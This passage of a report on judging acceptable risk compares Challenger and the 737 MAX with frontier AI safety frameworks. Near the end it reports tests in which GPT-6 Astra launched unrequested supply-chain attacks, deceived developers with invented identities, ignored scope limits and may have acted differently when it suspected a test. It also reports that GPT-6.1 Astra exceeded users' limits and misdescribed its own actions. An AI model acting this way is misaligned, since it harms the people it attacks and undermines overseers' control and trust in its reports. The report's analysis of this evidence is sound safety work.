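The third step, taking more care where failure would be more severe, assumes that careful development makes failures less frequent. This is plausible, but the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the ISO guidance says only that the relationship "can be presumed" for some systematic faults. Critics such as the computer scientist John McDermid complained in 2001 that little evidence linked the methods that software standards prescribe to the failure rates people hoped to achieve. In 2007, a committee of the US National Research Council argued that following a good process was not enough, and that developers should provide direct evidence that their software is dependable.

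The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails. Edward Adams, who studied IBM software in the 1980s, found that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. A few others caused most of the failures. The Johner Institute roughly estimates that Windows XP had more than a million defects, yet it ran for an average of 300 hours between failures. If the defects were equally likely to cause a failure, each would do so about once in 36,000 years. A team could remove thousands of such faults with almost no effect on reliability, while a single missed fault in a common operation could make the program fail every day.

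Defenders of the process can point out that investigators have traced few, if any, fatal airliner crashes to software that departed from its written requirements. This is good evidence for the whole system of precautions, but it is hard to know how much software assurance contributed, because aircraft also have backup systems and trained pilots. The record also provides little evidence about mistakes in the requirements themselves.

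Those mistakes matter more for AI, because no one writes requirements for most of what a model learns. An aviation engineer can trace each line of code to a requirement, and a reviewer can check whether the line is needed. A neural network has nothing similar to trace. The National Academies describe a system that learned to tell bears from dogs partly by whether there was snow in the background. A developer could collect the pictures carefully, label them perfectly and document every step, and still train a system that mistakes a husky in the snow for a bear.

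Developers can put more effort into severe failures in other ways. The report recommends dividing a system's intended use into scenarios and demanding higher accuracy where an error would do more harm. For the agent, this might mean training and testing it far more heavily on tasks with irreplaceable records than on tasks with temporary files. A separate team should decide what test data it needs and collect that data itself. These measures justify more confidence than a certificate that the developer followed its procedures. But the report also finds that some assumptions behind the tests cannot be checked before release, especially the assumption that future surprises will resemble known ones.

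A general-purpose model also makes it hard to choose the right level of care. Aviation engineers can assign the flight controls to level A and the passengers' entertainment system to a much lower level. The same language model may write a birthday poem for one customer and change a hospital database for another. Its developer would have to build the whole model to the level of care its most dangerous use requires, or leave the necessary protection to the company that connects it to the database.

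### Watching the system in use

The ISO guidance recommends closer monitoring of devices that use new technology, including studies of patients after the device goes on sale. Monitoring is in some ways easier for AI than for older products. A device maker may have to wait for hospitals to report problems, while an AI developer can often record every command its agent runs and change every copy on the day it finds a problem. The developer can also start the agent on a few tasks and add more only if it behaves well.

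But each update can also make the developer's earlier counts out of date. The National Academies argue that systems in an open world need developers to continually detect new situations, collect data about them and retrain. Developers may therefore have to start counting again each time they retrain.

Monitoring also works only if someone can see the failure and the first few instances cause tolerable harm. Customers notice when a database disappears, but a patient who receives slightly wrong advice from a chatbot may never connect it with her later illness, and a regulator who counted complaints would conclude that the advice was good. If a single failure could kill many people, waiting for one is not an acceptable way to find the rate. Engineers of nuclear plants and aircraft therefore look for smaller warnings, such as leaking valves and backups that fail to start. For the agent, blocked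 attempts at deletion can be such a warning.

Older industries also have a long accident record, which AI developers can't get by copying their rules. The FAA may not know how often a particular brake failure will occur, but regulators know how often airliners crash, and they have revised their design rules after accidents for decades. If the brake rule were badly wrong, the accident record would probably have shown it by now. A new AI agent has no such record. The company can still limit the agent's permissions and keep backups out of its reach, since those measures work whatever the failure rate is, but the company has much less reason to assume that a thorough development process has made the remaining failures rare.

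## Two decisions to continue with a known failure: Challenger and the 737 MAX

In January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* even though hot gas had damaged booster rocket seals on earlier shuttle flights. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. In late 2018, after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the FAA let airlines keep flying the model even though the agency's own analysts projected about 15 more fatal crashes unless Boeing changed the design. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. Investigators published enough about both decisions for outsiders to check what people knew and assumed.

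### Damaged seals

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between them. If hot gas got past both rings, it could burn through the joint. *Implications and Ramifications of Engineering Design of Field Joint for Space Shuttle* (Sankar, Sankar and colleagues, 2000) recounts that NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had trouble with these joints between 1972 and 1980 and fitted larger rings and thicker shims. The boosters then worked on all 24 launches before *Challenger*'s last. But when engineers took the recovered boosters apart, they sometimes found that gas had eroded a ring or blown past it. These findings were stronger evidence than a tester's demonstration, because the damage had happened in use and more than once.

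NASA kept a Critical Items List of parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and its policy forbade flying with such parts unless managers granted a waiver. Each waiver relied on a written reason for keeping the part. After the Challenger accident, a National Academies committee reviewed the system and concluded that NASA used these reasons to justify existing designs. It found little emphasis on creative ways to eliminate the failures.

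Managers also treated each flight that survived ring damage as evidence that the next one would. The physicist Richard Feynman criticizes this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compares this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge would not have a safety factor of three, because its beams were not supposed to crack at all. The rings were not supposed to erode either, and since nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

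### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The clean record could not settle the disagreement, because NASA had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss even if the true failure rate was 1 in 100. By the rule of three, 24 clean flights show only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 8. However, Feynman points out that a shuttle with a failure rate near 1 in 100 would also have near failures, such as the eroded rings.

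Some data supported the engineers' estimate. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care could bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and that on a crewed flight "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Engineers do take more care when lives are at stake, but that hardly justifies a rate a thousand times lower. NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, told IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) that "Statistics don't count for anything". NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights when it retired the fleet in 2011.

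The disagreement extended to the main engines, which worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman made his own estimate from the test record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about 16 times, with only three failures in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one unexpected failure. Each engine ran for 500 seconds per mission, so he estimated about one failure per engine in 500 missions. This estimate excluded the problems that engineers already knew about and had not solved.

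He also found that NASA had loosened its rules for approving engine parts. The original rule, borrowed from the FAA, required two samples to run for twice the approved time without failing, and a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure. NASA later approved blades for 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found cracks at that running time. It now counted a blade as failed only if the blade broke completely, and under that definition no engine had failed.

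### The record of cold launches

On the evening before the launch, with the temperature expected to fall below freezing, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA to wait until it was at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to fill a gap. NASA managers challenged the advice, and after a private discussion Thiokol's managers withdrew it. In its final recommendation, the company described the temperature data as "not conclusive on predicting primary O-ring blowby".

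The engineers had plotted temperature against ring damage, but *Examples and applications*, a set of statistics notes, explains that they left out the flights without damage because they thought those flights contributed no information. On the seven flights that remained, the coldest had two damaged rings, but so did one of the warmest, at 75°F. The pattern looks different with all the flights included. Simonoff (1999) lists 23 of the 24, since one pair of boosters had sunk:

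| Temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged rings |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–69°F | 6 | 0 |
| 70–75°F | 8 | 3 |
| 76–81°F | 5 | 0 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 250. This figure slightly exaggerates the evidence because the flights were grouped after the results were known. Simonoff adds that on the 75°F flight, gas blew past the two rings without eroding them, whereas every other damaged flight had erosion.

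Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, reanalysed this record in 1989 to find out what NASA could have predicted. They used *logistic regression*, which fits a curve to events that either happen or don't. If p is the probability that a primary ring suffers damage at temperature T, the curve is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + bT

so p always stays between 0 and 1. Fitting it to Simonoff's figures gives a of about 5.09 and b of about −0.116. At 60°F, each ring then has about a 14% chance of damage. At 31°F, the launch temperature, the chance is about 82%, so on average five of the six primary rings in these joints would suffer damage.

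A shuttle can survive damage to a primary ring if the second ring holds. Taking this into account, Dalal and his colleagues estimated at least a 13% probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. They also expressed their uncertainty as a distribution over failure probabilities, much as Kaplan and Garrick recommend, and its average at the launch temperature was at least 16%.

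These figures are uncertain because the launch was 22 degrees colder than any flight in the data, and the curve may not continue that far. The statisticians also knew which variable to study because the shuttle had already been lost. But the managers did not need a figure as precise as 13%. They were choosing between launching that morning and waiting for a warmer day, and their incomplete evidence indicated that waiting was safer. Learned Hand's formula also favors waiting over a wide range of estimates. NASA later paid about $1.7 billion for a replacement shuttle, so reducing the chance of losing one by 11 percentage points was worth nearly $190 million, not counting the seven lives. Even a reduction of one point would have been worth $17 million. A short delay would have been inconvenient, but NASA had already postponed this flight several times.

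### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) gives the best-known explanation of how NASA came to accept the damage. She called this process the *normalization of deviance*. When engineers first found an eroded ring, they treated it as a departure from the design, investigated it, and concluded through the official review process that the joint was still safe to fly. The next review started from that conclusion. Each time the damage was slightly worse, they compared it with what they had already accepted, so they gradually came to expect what had been a signal of danger. Vaughan argued that this could happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. Schedule pressure mattered, but mainly because it had shaped what everyone regarded as normal.

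The theory explains why the waivers and successful flights reassured people who were neither stupid nor corrupt. One objection is that it understates how much individuals were to blame. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his company in July 1985 that a joint failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order", and he argued against the launch the night before. At least some of the people who worked most closely on the O-rings did not consider the damage normal, and managers overruled them. Vaughan could reply that the same engineers had helped to justify earlier flights, which made their sudden objection harder to believe. That explains why the managers were unconvinced, but they still had the power to delay the launch.

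Feynman's appendix is also evidence that the process was not inevitable at NASA. The group that checked the shuttle's software treated any error found during verification as very serious and studied how it had arisen. It had found such errors only about six times. The group worked under the same pressure to launch on time, and managers had suggested cutting its tests, but Feynman saw no gradual lowering of standards.

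The label "normalization" is also difficult to use because people usually apply it after an accident. Engineers constantly find unexpected results, and after investigating, they are often right to conclude that the original design limit was too strict. To tell the two apart before anything goes wrong, someone has to ask whether the engineers now understand the cause or have only become used to the result.

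### What the FAA knew after the first crash

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft, a 737 MAX, had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on this flight that sensor was wrong. Joe Jacobsen (2024), an FAA engineer at the time of the crash, testified that when a colleague sent him the flight data, it was immediately obvious to him that the aircraft had a serious design flaw. The FAA confirmed in written answers published by the House Transportation Committee (2020) that it knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down.

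On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive. According to the House Transportation Committee (2019), it warned of "significant altitude loss, and possible impact with terrain" and pointed pilots to an existing procedure. If the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, kept moving by itself, they should switch off its motor. The directive did not mention MCAS. The FAA explained that the name did not appear in pilots' manuals, and that a crew in an emergency should concentrate on the stabiliser instead of trying to diagnose a system they had never heard of. The FAA had also decided that Boeing would have to redesign the software.

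The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a risk assessment that FAA analysts completed on 3 December. They estimated that, even with the directive, an uncorrected fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing more than 2,900 people. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year throughout, that would be one crash in about 29 million flight hours, roughly 35 times the target rate for a catastrophic failure. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying while it waited. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

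On 10 March 2019, MCAS forced down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, again because of a faulty sensor reading, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### One crew in a hundred

The projection of 15 crashes covered 30 years, but the FAA was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly for the next eight months. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years come to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. If about 400 aircraft were in service on average until the end of July, they would fly for about 270 aircraft-years, and the chance of a crash would be about 3%. The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, told CNBC that the agency had used the analysis to decide how quickly to require a fix, FlightGlobal reported. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's.

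However, the result depended on how pilots would respond. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and react within 10 seconds. If a crash happens whenever the software malfunctions and the crew fails to cope, the projection rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail:

| Crews who fail to cope | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes before the July fix |
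|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 1.4 |

On this simple model, about three crews would face the malfunction before the fix arrived, and the FAA was relying on all of them to cope.

There was already reason to doubt that crews would recover from the malfunction. Two crews had faced it in service, both in the same Lion Air aircraft. The first recovered, and the second crashed the next day. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts is about 2%. The FAA could fairly reply that it was studying the malfunction only because of the crash, and that neither crew had read its directive. But it had no comparable record of crews who had read it.

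Boeing also had evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. Under FAA guidance, pilots should recognise and react to such a problem in four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found mentions of the test in at least six internal Boeing documents, but no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about it. One slow pilot doesn't establish a failure rate, but the test gives some reason to doubt the figure of one in 100.

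The assumption that a crew would recognise a moving stabiliser also left out much of what pilots would experience. The faulty sensor could make the control column vibrate and set off several speed and altitude warnings, all at once. On most of the aircraft, the alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots corrected it, and Boeing had judged repeated activations to be no worse than one.

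The report by the committee's Democratic majority calls the decision gambling with the public's safety. In Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), two senior Republicans on the committee said the FAA had followed its process for certifying the aircraft but had relied on assumptions that it now had to re-examine. Both can be true, since an agency can follow its process correctly and still use a poor estimate.

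### Where each decision went wrong

NASA's lack of a reliable failure rate for the joint does not fully explain the launch. Even without one, it could have followed its engineers' advice not to launch outside the range of temperatures it had experience of. Its managers had an official figure of 1 in 100,000, and admitting that they didn't know the frequency would have been safer. The FAA did have an estimate for the 737 MAX, with a stated method behind it, but having the estimate did not prevent the passengers' deaths.

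Poor use of evidence contributed to both decisions. With *Challenger*, people had collected the important data but left most of the flights off the chart. Someone could have added them by hand within an hour. The FAA lacked data on how crews would respond to the malfunction. It could have tested a sample of ordinary airline crews in a simulator, with all the warnings sounding. If the true failure rate had been 1 in 10, testing 30 crews would have had a 96% chance of revealing at least one failure. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 100 would fail, about 300 crews would all have had to succeed. Those tests would have taken time, but the FAA could have grounded the aircraft until they were finished.

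Neither organisation had limited the harm a failure could cause. Challenger's second O-ring was made of the same rubber as the first and sat in the same cold joint, so it could fail along with the first instead of backing it up. The crew also had no way to escape during the launch. On the 737 MAX, the pilots were the backup. A Boeing official told American Airlines pilots in November 2018 that MCAS and a trained pilot were "part of the system", and the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, later defended the decision in similar terms. But a directive only gives pilots information, which engineers normally rank below a safer design or a protective device. Boeing's planned fix would have limited the harm by stopping MCAS from activating repeatedly, but it was not yet in the aircraft.

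The most serious fault in the 737 MAX decision seems to be that nothing capped what the software could do. The lives of everyone on board therefore depended on the FAA's one-in-100 guess about the pilots. With a cap, that guess could have been badly wrong without causing a crash.

The astronauts knew they were doing something dangerous, but Feynman doubted that NASA had been frank with them about how dangerous. The Rogers Commission found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it. The engineers felt they had to prove the launch unsafe, when NASA's reviews were supposed to establish that it was safe. Reversing the burden of proof probably did more harm than the missing number, because no one could have proved from 23 flights that the joint would fail.

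The passengers on the second 737 MAX were further from the decision. They could not have agreed to the risk, because the FAA's projection became public only in December 2019, when the House committee released it. Bahrami told investigators that he did not know the details of the analysis, and the committee could not establish which of the agency's senior leaders had seen it. Pilots also had a strong interest in the decision, but many learned of MCAS only after the Lion Air crash. By Hansson's standard, the people at risk had neither consented nor been assured that the arrangement was to their advantage.

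### Choosing cases by their outcome

Both decisions are famous because people died, so they are a poor guide to how often accepting a known failure turns out well. NASA launched many flights with waivers for critical parts, and nearly all returned safely. The FAA regularly allows aircraft to stay in service for a limited time while airlines wait for a repair, and Congress never holds hearings on most of those decisions.

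Suppose an investigator studies ten decisions that ended in disaster and finds overconfident estimates in all of them. Suppose also that 990 similar decisions did not end in disaster. If 900 of those also involved overconfident estimates, a decision with an overconfident estimate has about a 1.1% chance of disaster, barely above the 1% average for all 1,000 decisions. If only 40 did, the chance is 20%. The investigator can't tell which is true from the ten disasters alone.

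A bad outcome also doesn't prove that the decision was bad. If the FAA's assumption was right, there was a 3% chance of a crash before the fix, and a regulator who took 36 such risks would expect about one crash even if every estimate was correct. The second crash was still strong evidence against the assumption, because it was about 27 times as likely if half of all crews fail as if one in 100 does. The mistake in launching *Challenger* is easier to establish without relying on the outcome. By the statisticians' estimate, the shuttle may have had as much as an 87% chance of surviving the joint failure that morning. If it had survived, the launch would have been just as unwise, and managers would probably have cited it as the 25th success.

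*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* includes examples of both failures and successes in responding to warnings about a system's performance. To find out how often accepting a known failure goes well, researchers would have to choose the decisions before knowing how they ended, for example by following every waiver on NASA's list or every FAA directive that allowed aircraft to keep flying before a permanent fix. They would also need to record near misses, since a decision that ended safely may have come close to disaster.

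## How AI developers and regulators judge known failures acceptable

NASA had an official failure rate for the shuttle, and the FAA had a projection for the 737 MAX. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as *frontier models*, rarely publish a failure rate or a projection for the worst failures they know about. They decide whether to release each model based on other evidence, such as what the model can do or how well its safeguards work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of three developers' policies by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's precautions are inadequate.

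### Capability thresholds

Developers' policies usually start with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. If a model is below the threshold, the developer argues that it cannot do the harm or give anyone much help in doing it. If that is right, nobody needs to know how often people will try to use the model for that harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for a model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, to carry out cyberattacks, and to speed up AI research. A model with "High" biological ability could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known threat. A model with "Critical" ability could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. Before tracking an ability, OpenAI must identify a plausible chain of events that leads to severe harm, but it doesn't have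 to estimate how often those events would occur.

The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that deletes a customer's database does far less damage than that, so a model can pass every threshold test and still be a poor choice for the company in the example.

OpenAI checks whether a model has reached a threshold by testing a version that almost never refuses requests and giving it the best available tools. Automated tests come first, and experts investigate when the results are unclear. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people often find ways to get more out of a model after its release. The argument that a model hasn't reached the threshold is therefore strongest when its results fall far short of it.

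When a developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can assume that the model has. OpenAI has done this, and so did Anthropic in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without having established that the model needed them. This rule requires the developer to rule out the danger, whereas the engineers on the evening before *Challenger*'s launch felt they had to prove it.

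The argument that a model's limitations make it safe to release stops working once the model is capable enough. In April 2025, OpenAI still made this argument for its models in the areas it tracked. By September 2026, it had a model at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

### Safeguards judged sufficient

Once a model reaches the High level, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, safeguards must also do this during development. For each way the harm could happen, OpenAI chooses safeguards, decides how to measure them, and sets how effective they must be.

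Some of OpenAI's safeguards protect against malicious users. The model may refuse dangerous requests, monitors may catch people who get past the refusals, or OpenAI may give access only to people it trusts. Other safeguards protect against a *misaligned* model, one that does harm without anyone asking it to. OpenAI might argue that its model reliably follows instructions, that people or other AI systems would stop it in time, or that it lacks the permissions to do damage.

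The share of attempts that the safeguards stop then substitutes for the missing frequency. This share is often much easier to measure. For example, the company tested the permission check by sending it 30,000 forbidden commands. But the share can't be used to predict how many attempts will occur, and the framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

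A measured failure rate can greatly understate the risk from persistent attackers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes attempts to extract a model's private reasoning, which a rival could use to train a copy without the original's safeguards. Automated attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with updated ones. Even at the lower rate, someone who made 350 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The rates also cover only the attacks OpenAI tried.

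### Ratings in words

Anthropic publishes risk reports that end in a rating. In a 2025 pilot report, it assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would take misaligned actions that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible", based on evidence about the model's goals, its ability to act unnoticed and the monitoring around it. It later rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, as "low".

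Here a word such as "low" replaces a numerical frequency. Words are useful when nobody knows how to combine the evidence by formula, and they avoid the false precision of a figure such as 0.03%. But a reader can't tell whether "low" means 1 in 100 a year or 1 in 100,000, or how much worse it is than "very low". Two people could therefore read the same rating and reach opposite conclusions about whether to release the model.

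It is also hard to imagine what would show that a "low" rating was wrong, apart from a catastrophe. A single numerical rating would be no easier to check, because a year without a catastrophe is about equally likely at 1 in 1,000 and at 1 in 100,000. But many numerical ratings can be checked together. If a developer rated 40 separate risks at 1 in 100 a year, it should expect less than one of them to happen within a year. If four did, the ratings were almost certainly too low. Forty ratings of "low" imply no expected number to compare with what happened.

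Outsiders can still check the argument behind a rating. METR reviewed the pilot report and agreed with its conclusion but disputed some of its reasoning. A developer could also keep rating risks in words but state the range each word covers, as the ISO guidance for medical devices does in its example scale.

### Comparison with models already available

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges a release, it also considers the risk that other developers' models already create. If another company releases a weakly safeguarded model that can help people carry out cyberattacks, an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead, so OpenAI's strict safeguards prevent less harm. The framework then allows OpenAI to relax its requirements. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce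 the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

A comparison can justify a decision even when no one knows how often a failure occurs, as with the company that had to choose between two agents with the same flaw. This works only if the harm would happen anyway, which is plausible for some kinds of misuse. It does not excuse a model's own mistakes, because a developer's agent will delete just as many customer databases whether or not a rival's agent deletes some too.

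Small increases can also add up. If ten developers in turn each release a model that raises the risk 5% above its previous level, the total rises by 63%, although each developer could call its own contribution minor. The requirement to be more protective than the other developer limits this only weakly, because a small margin is enough to meet it. If the other developer's safeguards stop half of all attacks, safeguards that stop 51% would qualify, and only the condition about overall risk could still prevent the release.

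### Safety cases

Each method so far replaces the frequency with a single kind of evidence. A safety case can combine these kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades.

For the company with the agent, the main claim might be that no customer will permanently lose data. One supporting claim could be that the agent has no access to the backup server, and the server's settings would be the evidence. Another could be that staff can restore a customer's data within an hour, supported by the results of monthly drills. Neither supporting claim depends on how often the agent tries to delete data. A reviewer who doubts the main claim can ask for better evidence for the weakest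 supporting claim.

A safety case doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, an influential 2024 paper, says in a footnote that it uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk", so anyone who writes or reviews a case needs a standard from somewhere else.

People who write a safety case may also look mainly for evidence that supports it. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and left many hazards unresolved, largely because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. NASA's written reasons for keeping dangerous parts had the same weakness. An AI developer that has already announced a release date would face a similar temptation to look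 mainly for evidence that its system is safe.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, a legal duty to judge whether risks are acceptable. When the Act's duties for these systems take effect, Article 9 will require a provider to identify its system's known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The provider must eliminate or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it can't eliminate, and give users the information they need. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable".

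Article 9 of the EU AI Act doesn't set an acceptable level of risk for high-risk AI systems, but it requires providers to test them against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Providers choose these thresholds themselves, much as makers of medical devices set their own criteria for acceptable risk under ISO 14971. If the frequency of a failure is unknown, the provider has to judge whether the risk is acceptable without that figure.

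Other rules cover general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls *systemic risk*. Their developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do, though they may also use estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for abilities that emerge later, tests that fail to reveal what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around.

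The company with the agent could apply such a margin to a frequency. Its break-even rate is 1 in 10,000. If its past forecasts had been wrong by up to a factor of five, it would accept the risk only if the forecast were below 1 in 50,000. The margin makes the requirement stricter to allow for doubt about the estimate, and anyone can see how large the margin is.

Ziosi and colleagues, in their paper on open problems, find that developers' frameworks often leave out such margins. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the European code and a California law, does include them. It gives the example of treating a model as having crossed a threshold whenever OpenAI can't rule that out. This is a sensible precaution, but the margin applies only to the model's ability. The document gives no margin for how often harm might happen and no figure for an acceptable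 level of risk.

It sets a much lower bar for the harms it covers, including any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but is still working out how to assess manipulation. Most of its tiers for loss of control are exploratory. One of them describes a model that can reliably evade the people and systems monitoring it.

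OpenAI also has to record why it considers a risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. For the company with the agent, one such condition would be an administrator giving the agent access to the backup server. If the company writes this condition down in advance, somebody can check for it, even if nobody ever learns how often the agent deletes data.

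### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply these rules in September 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. With the right tools and access, the model could find new security flaws and work out how to attack well-defended systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released a public version that refuses advanced requests about hacking, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

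Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* summarises tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on the model before its release. In 29.2% of runs on cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment, Astra completed a *supply-chain attack* (tampering with software that others rely on) that nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers. In some runs it attacked targets after AISI had told it that anything not listed was off limits, and its reasoning identified an action as out of scope.

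This is strong evidence that Astra can fail in this way, and that under these conditions it failed more often than Sol. It would be a mistake to conclude that 29.2% of customers' tasks, or even of their cybersecurity tasks, will end in an attack. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and chose tasks that gave the model an opportunity. To estimate a frequency in use, someone would need at least two more figures:

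attacks per task = share of tasks that offer an opportunity × 0.292 × share of attacks that the safeguards miss

Nobody has published either of them. With some invented values, the result varies enormously:

| Tasks that offer an opportunity | Attacks that the safeguards miss | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 3,400 tasks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 340,000 tasks |
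| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 340 million tasks |

The highest and lowest frequencies differ by a factor of 100,000, although all three rows use AISI's result. The 29.2% figure might also be different outside the tests. AISI noted that the model may have suspected it was in a simulation. The model sometimes justified an attack by claiming that no harm would result, which would be a reasonable belief in a simulation, so it might attack less often in real work. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would attack more often in real work.

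GPT-5.5 carried out no attacks in AISI's tests, but AISI ran fewer tests on it. If there were 30 runs, for example, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on its attack rate at about 10%, so GPT-5.5 might have been no safer than Sol.

AISI's result is more useful for deciding how good the safeguards have to be. Suppose OpenAI wanted no more than one completed attack in a million tasks, and estimated that one task in 1,000 offers an opportunity for one. Without safeguards, there would be about 292 attacks per million tasks, so the safeguards could miss at most 1 in 290. OpenAI could test them against about 880 varied attacks. If the safeguards stopped every one, OpenAI could be 95% confident that they meet the requirement, as long as the attacks resembled those that Astra would attempt in use.

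### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. It also described its actions less reliably than its predecessor did.

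Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Jain also said that safety always involves a trade-off. In this case, OpenAI had been trying to stop the model from giving up on difficult tasks, but an agent that works harder to get past obstacles may also try harder to get past limits on what it is allowed to do.

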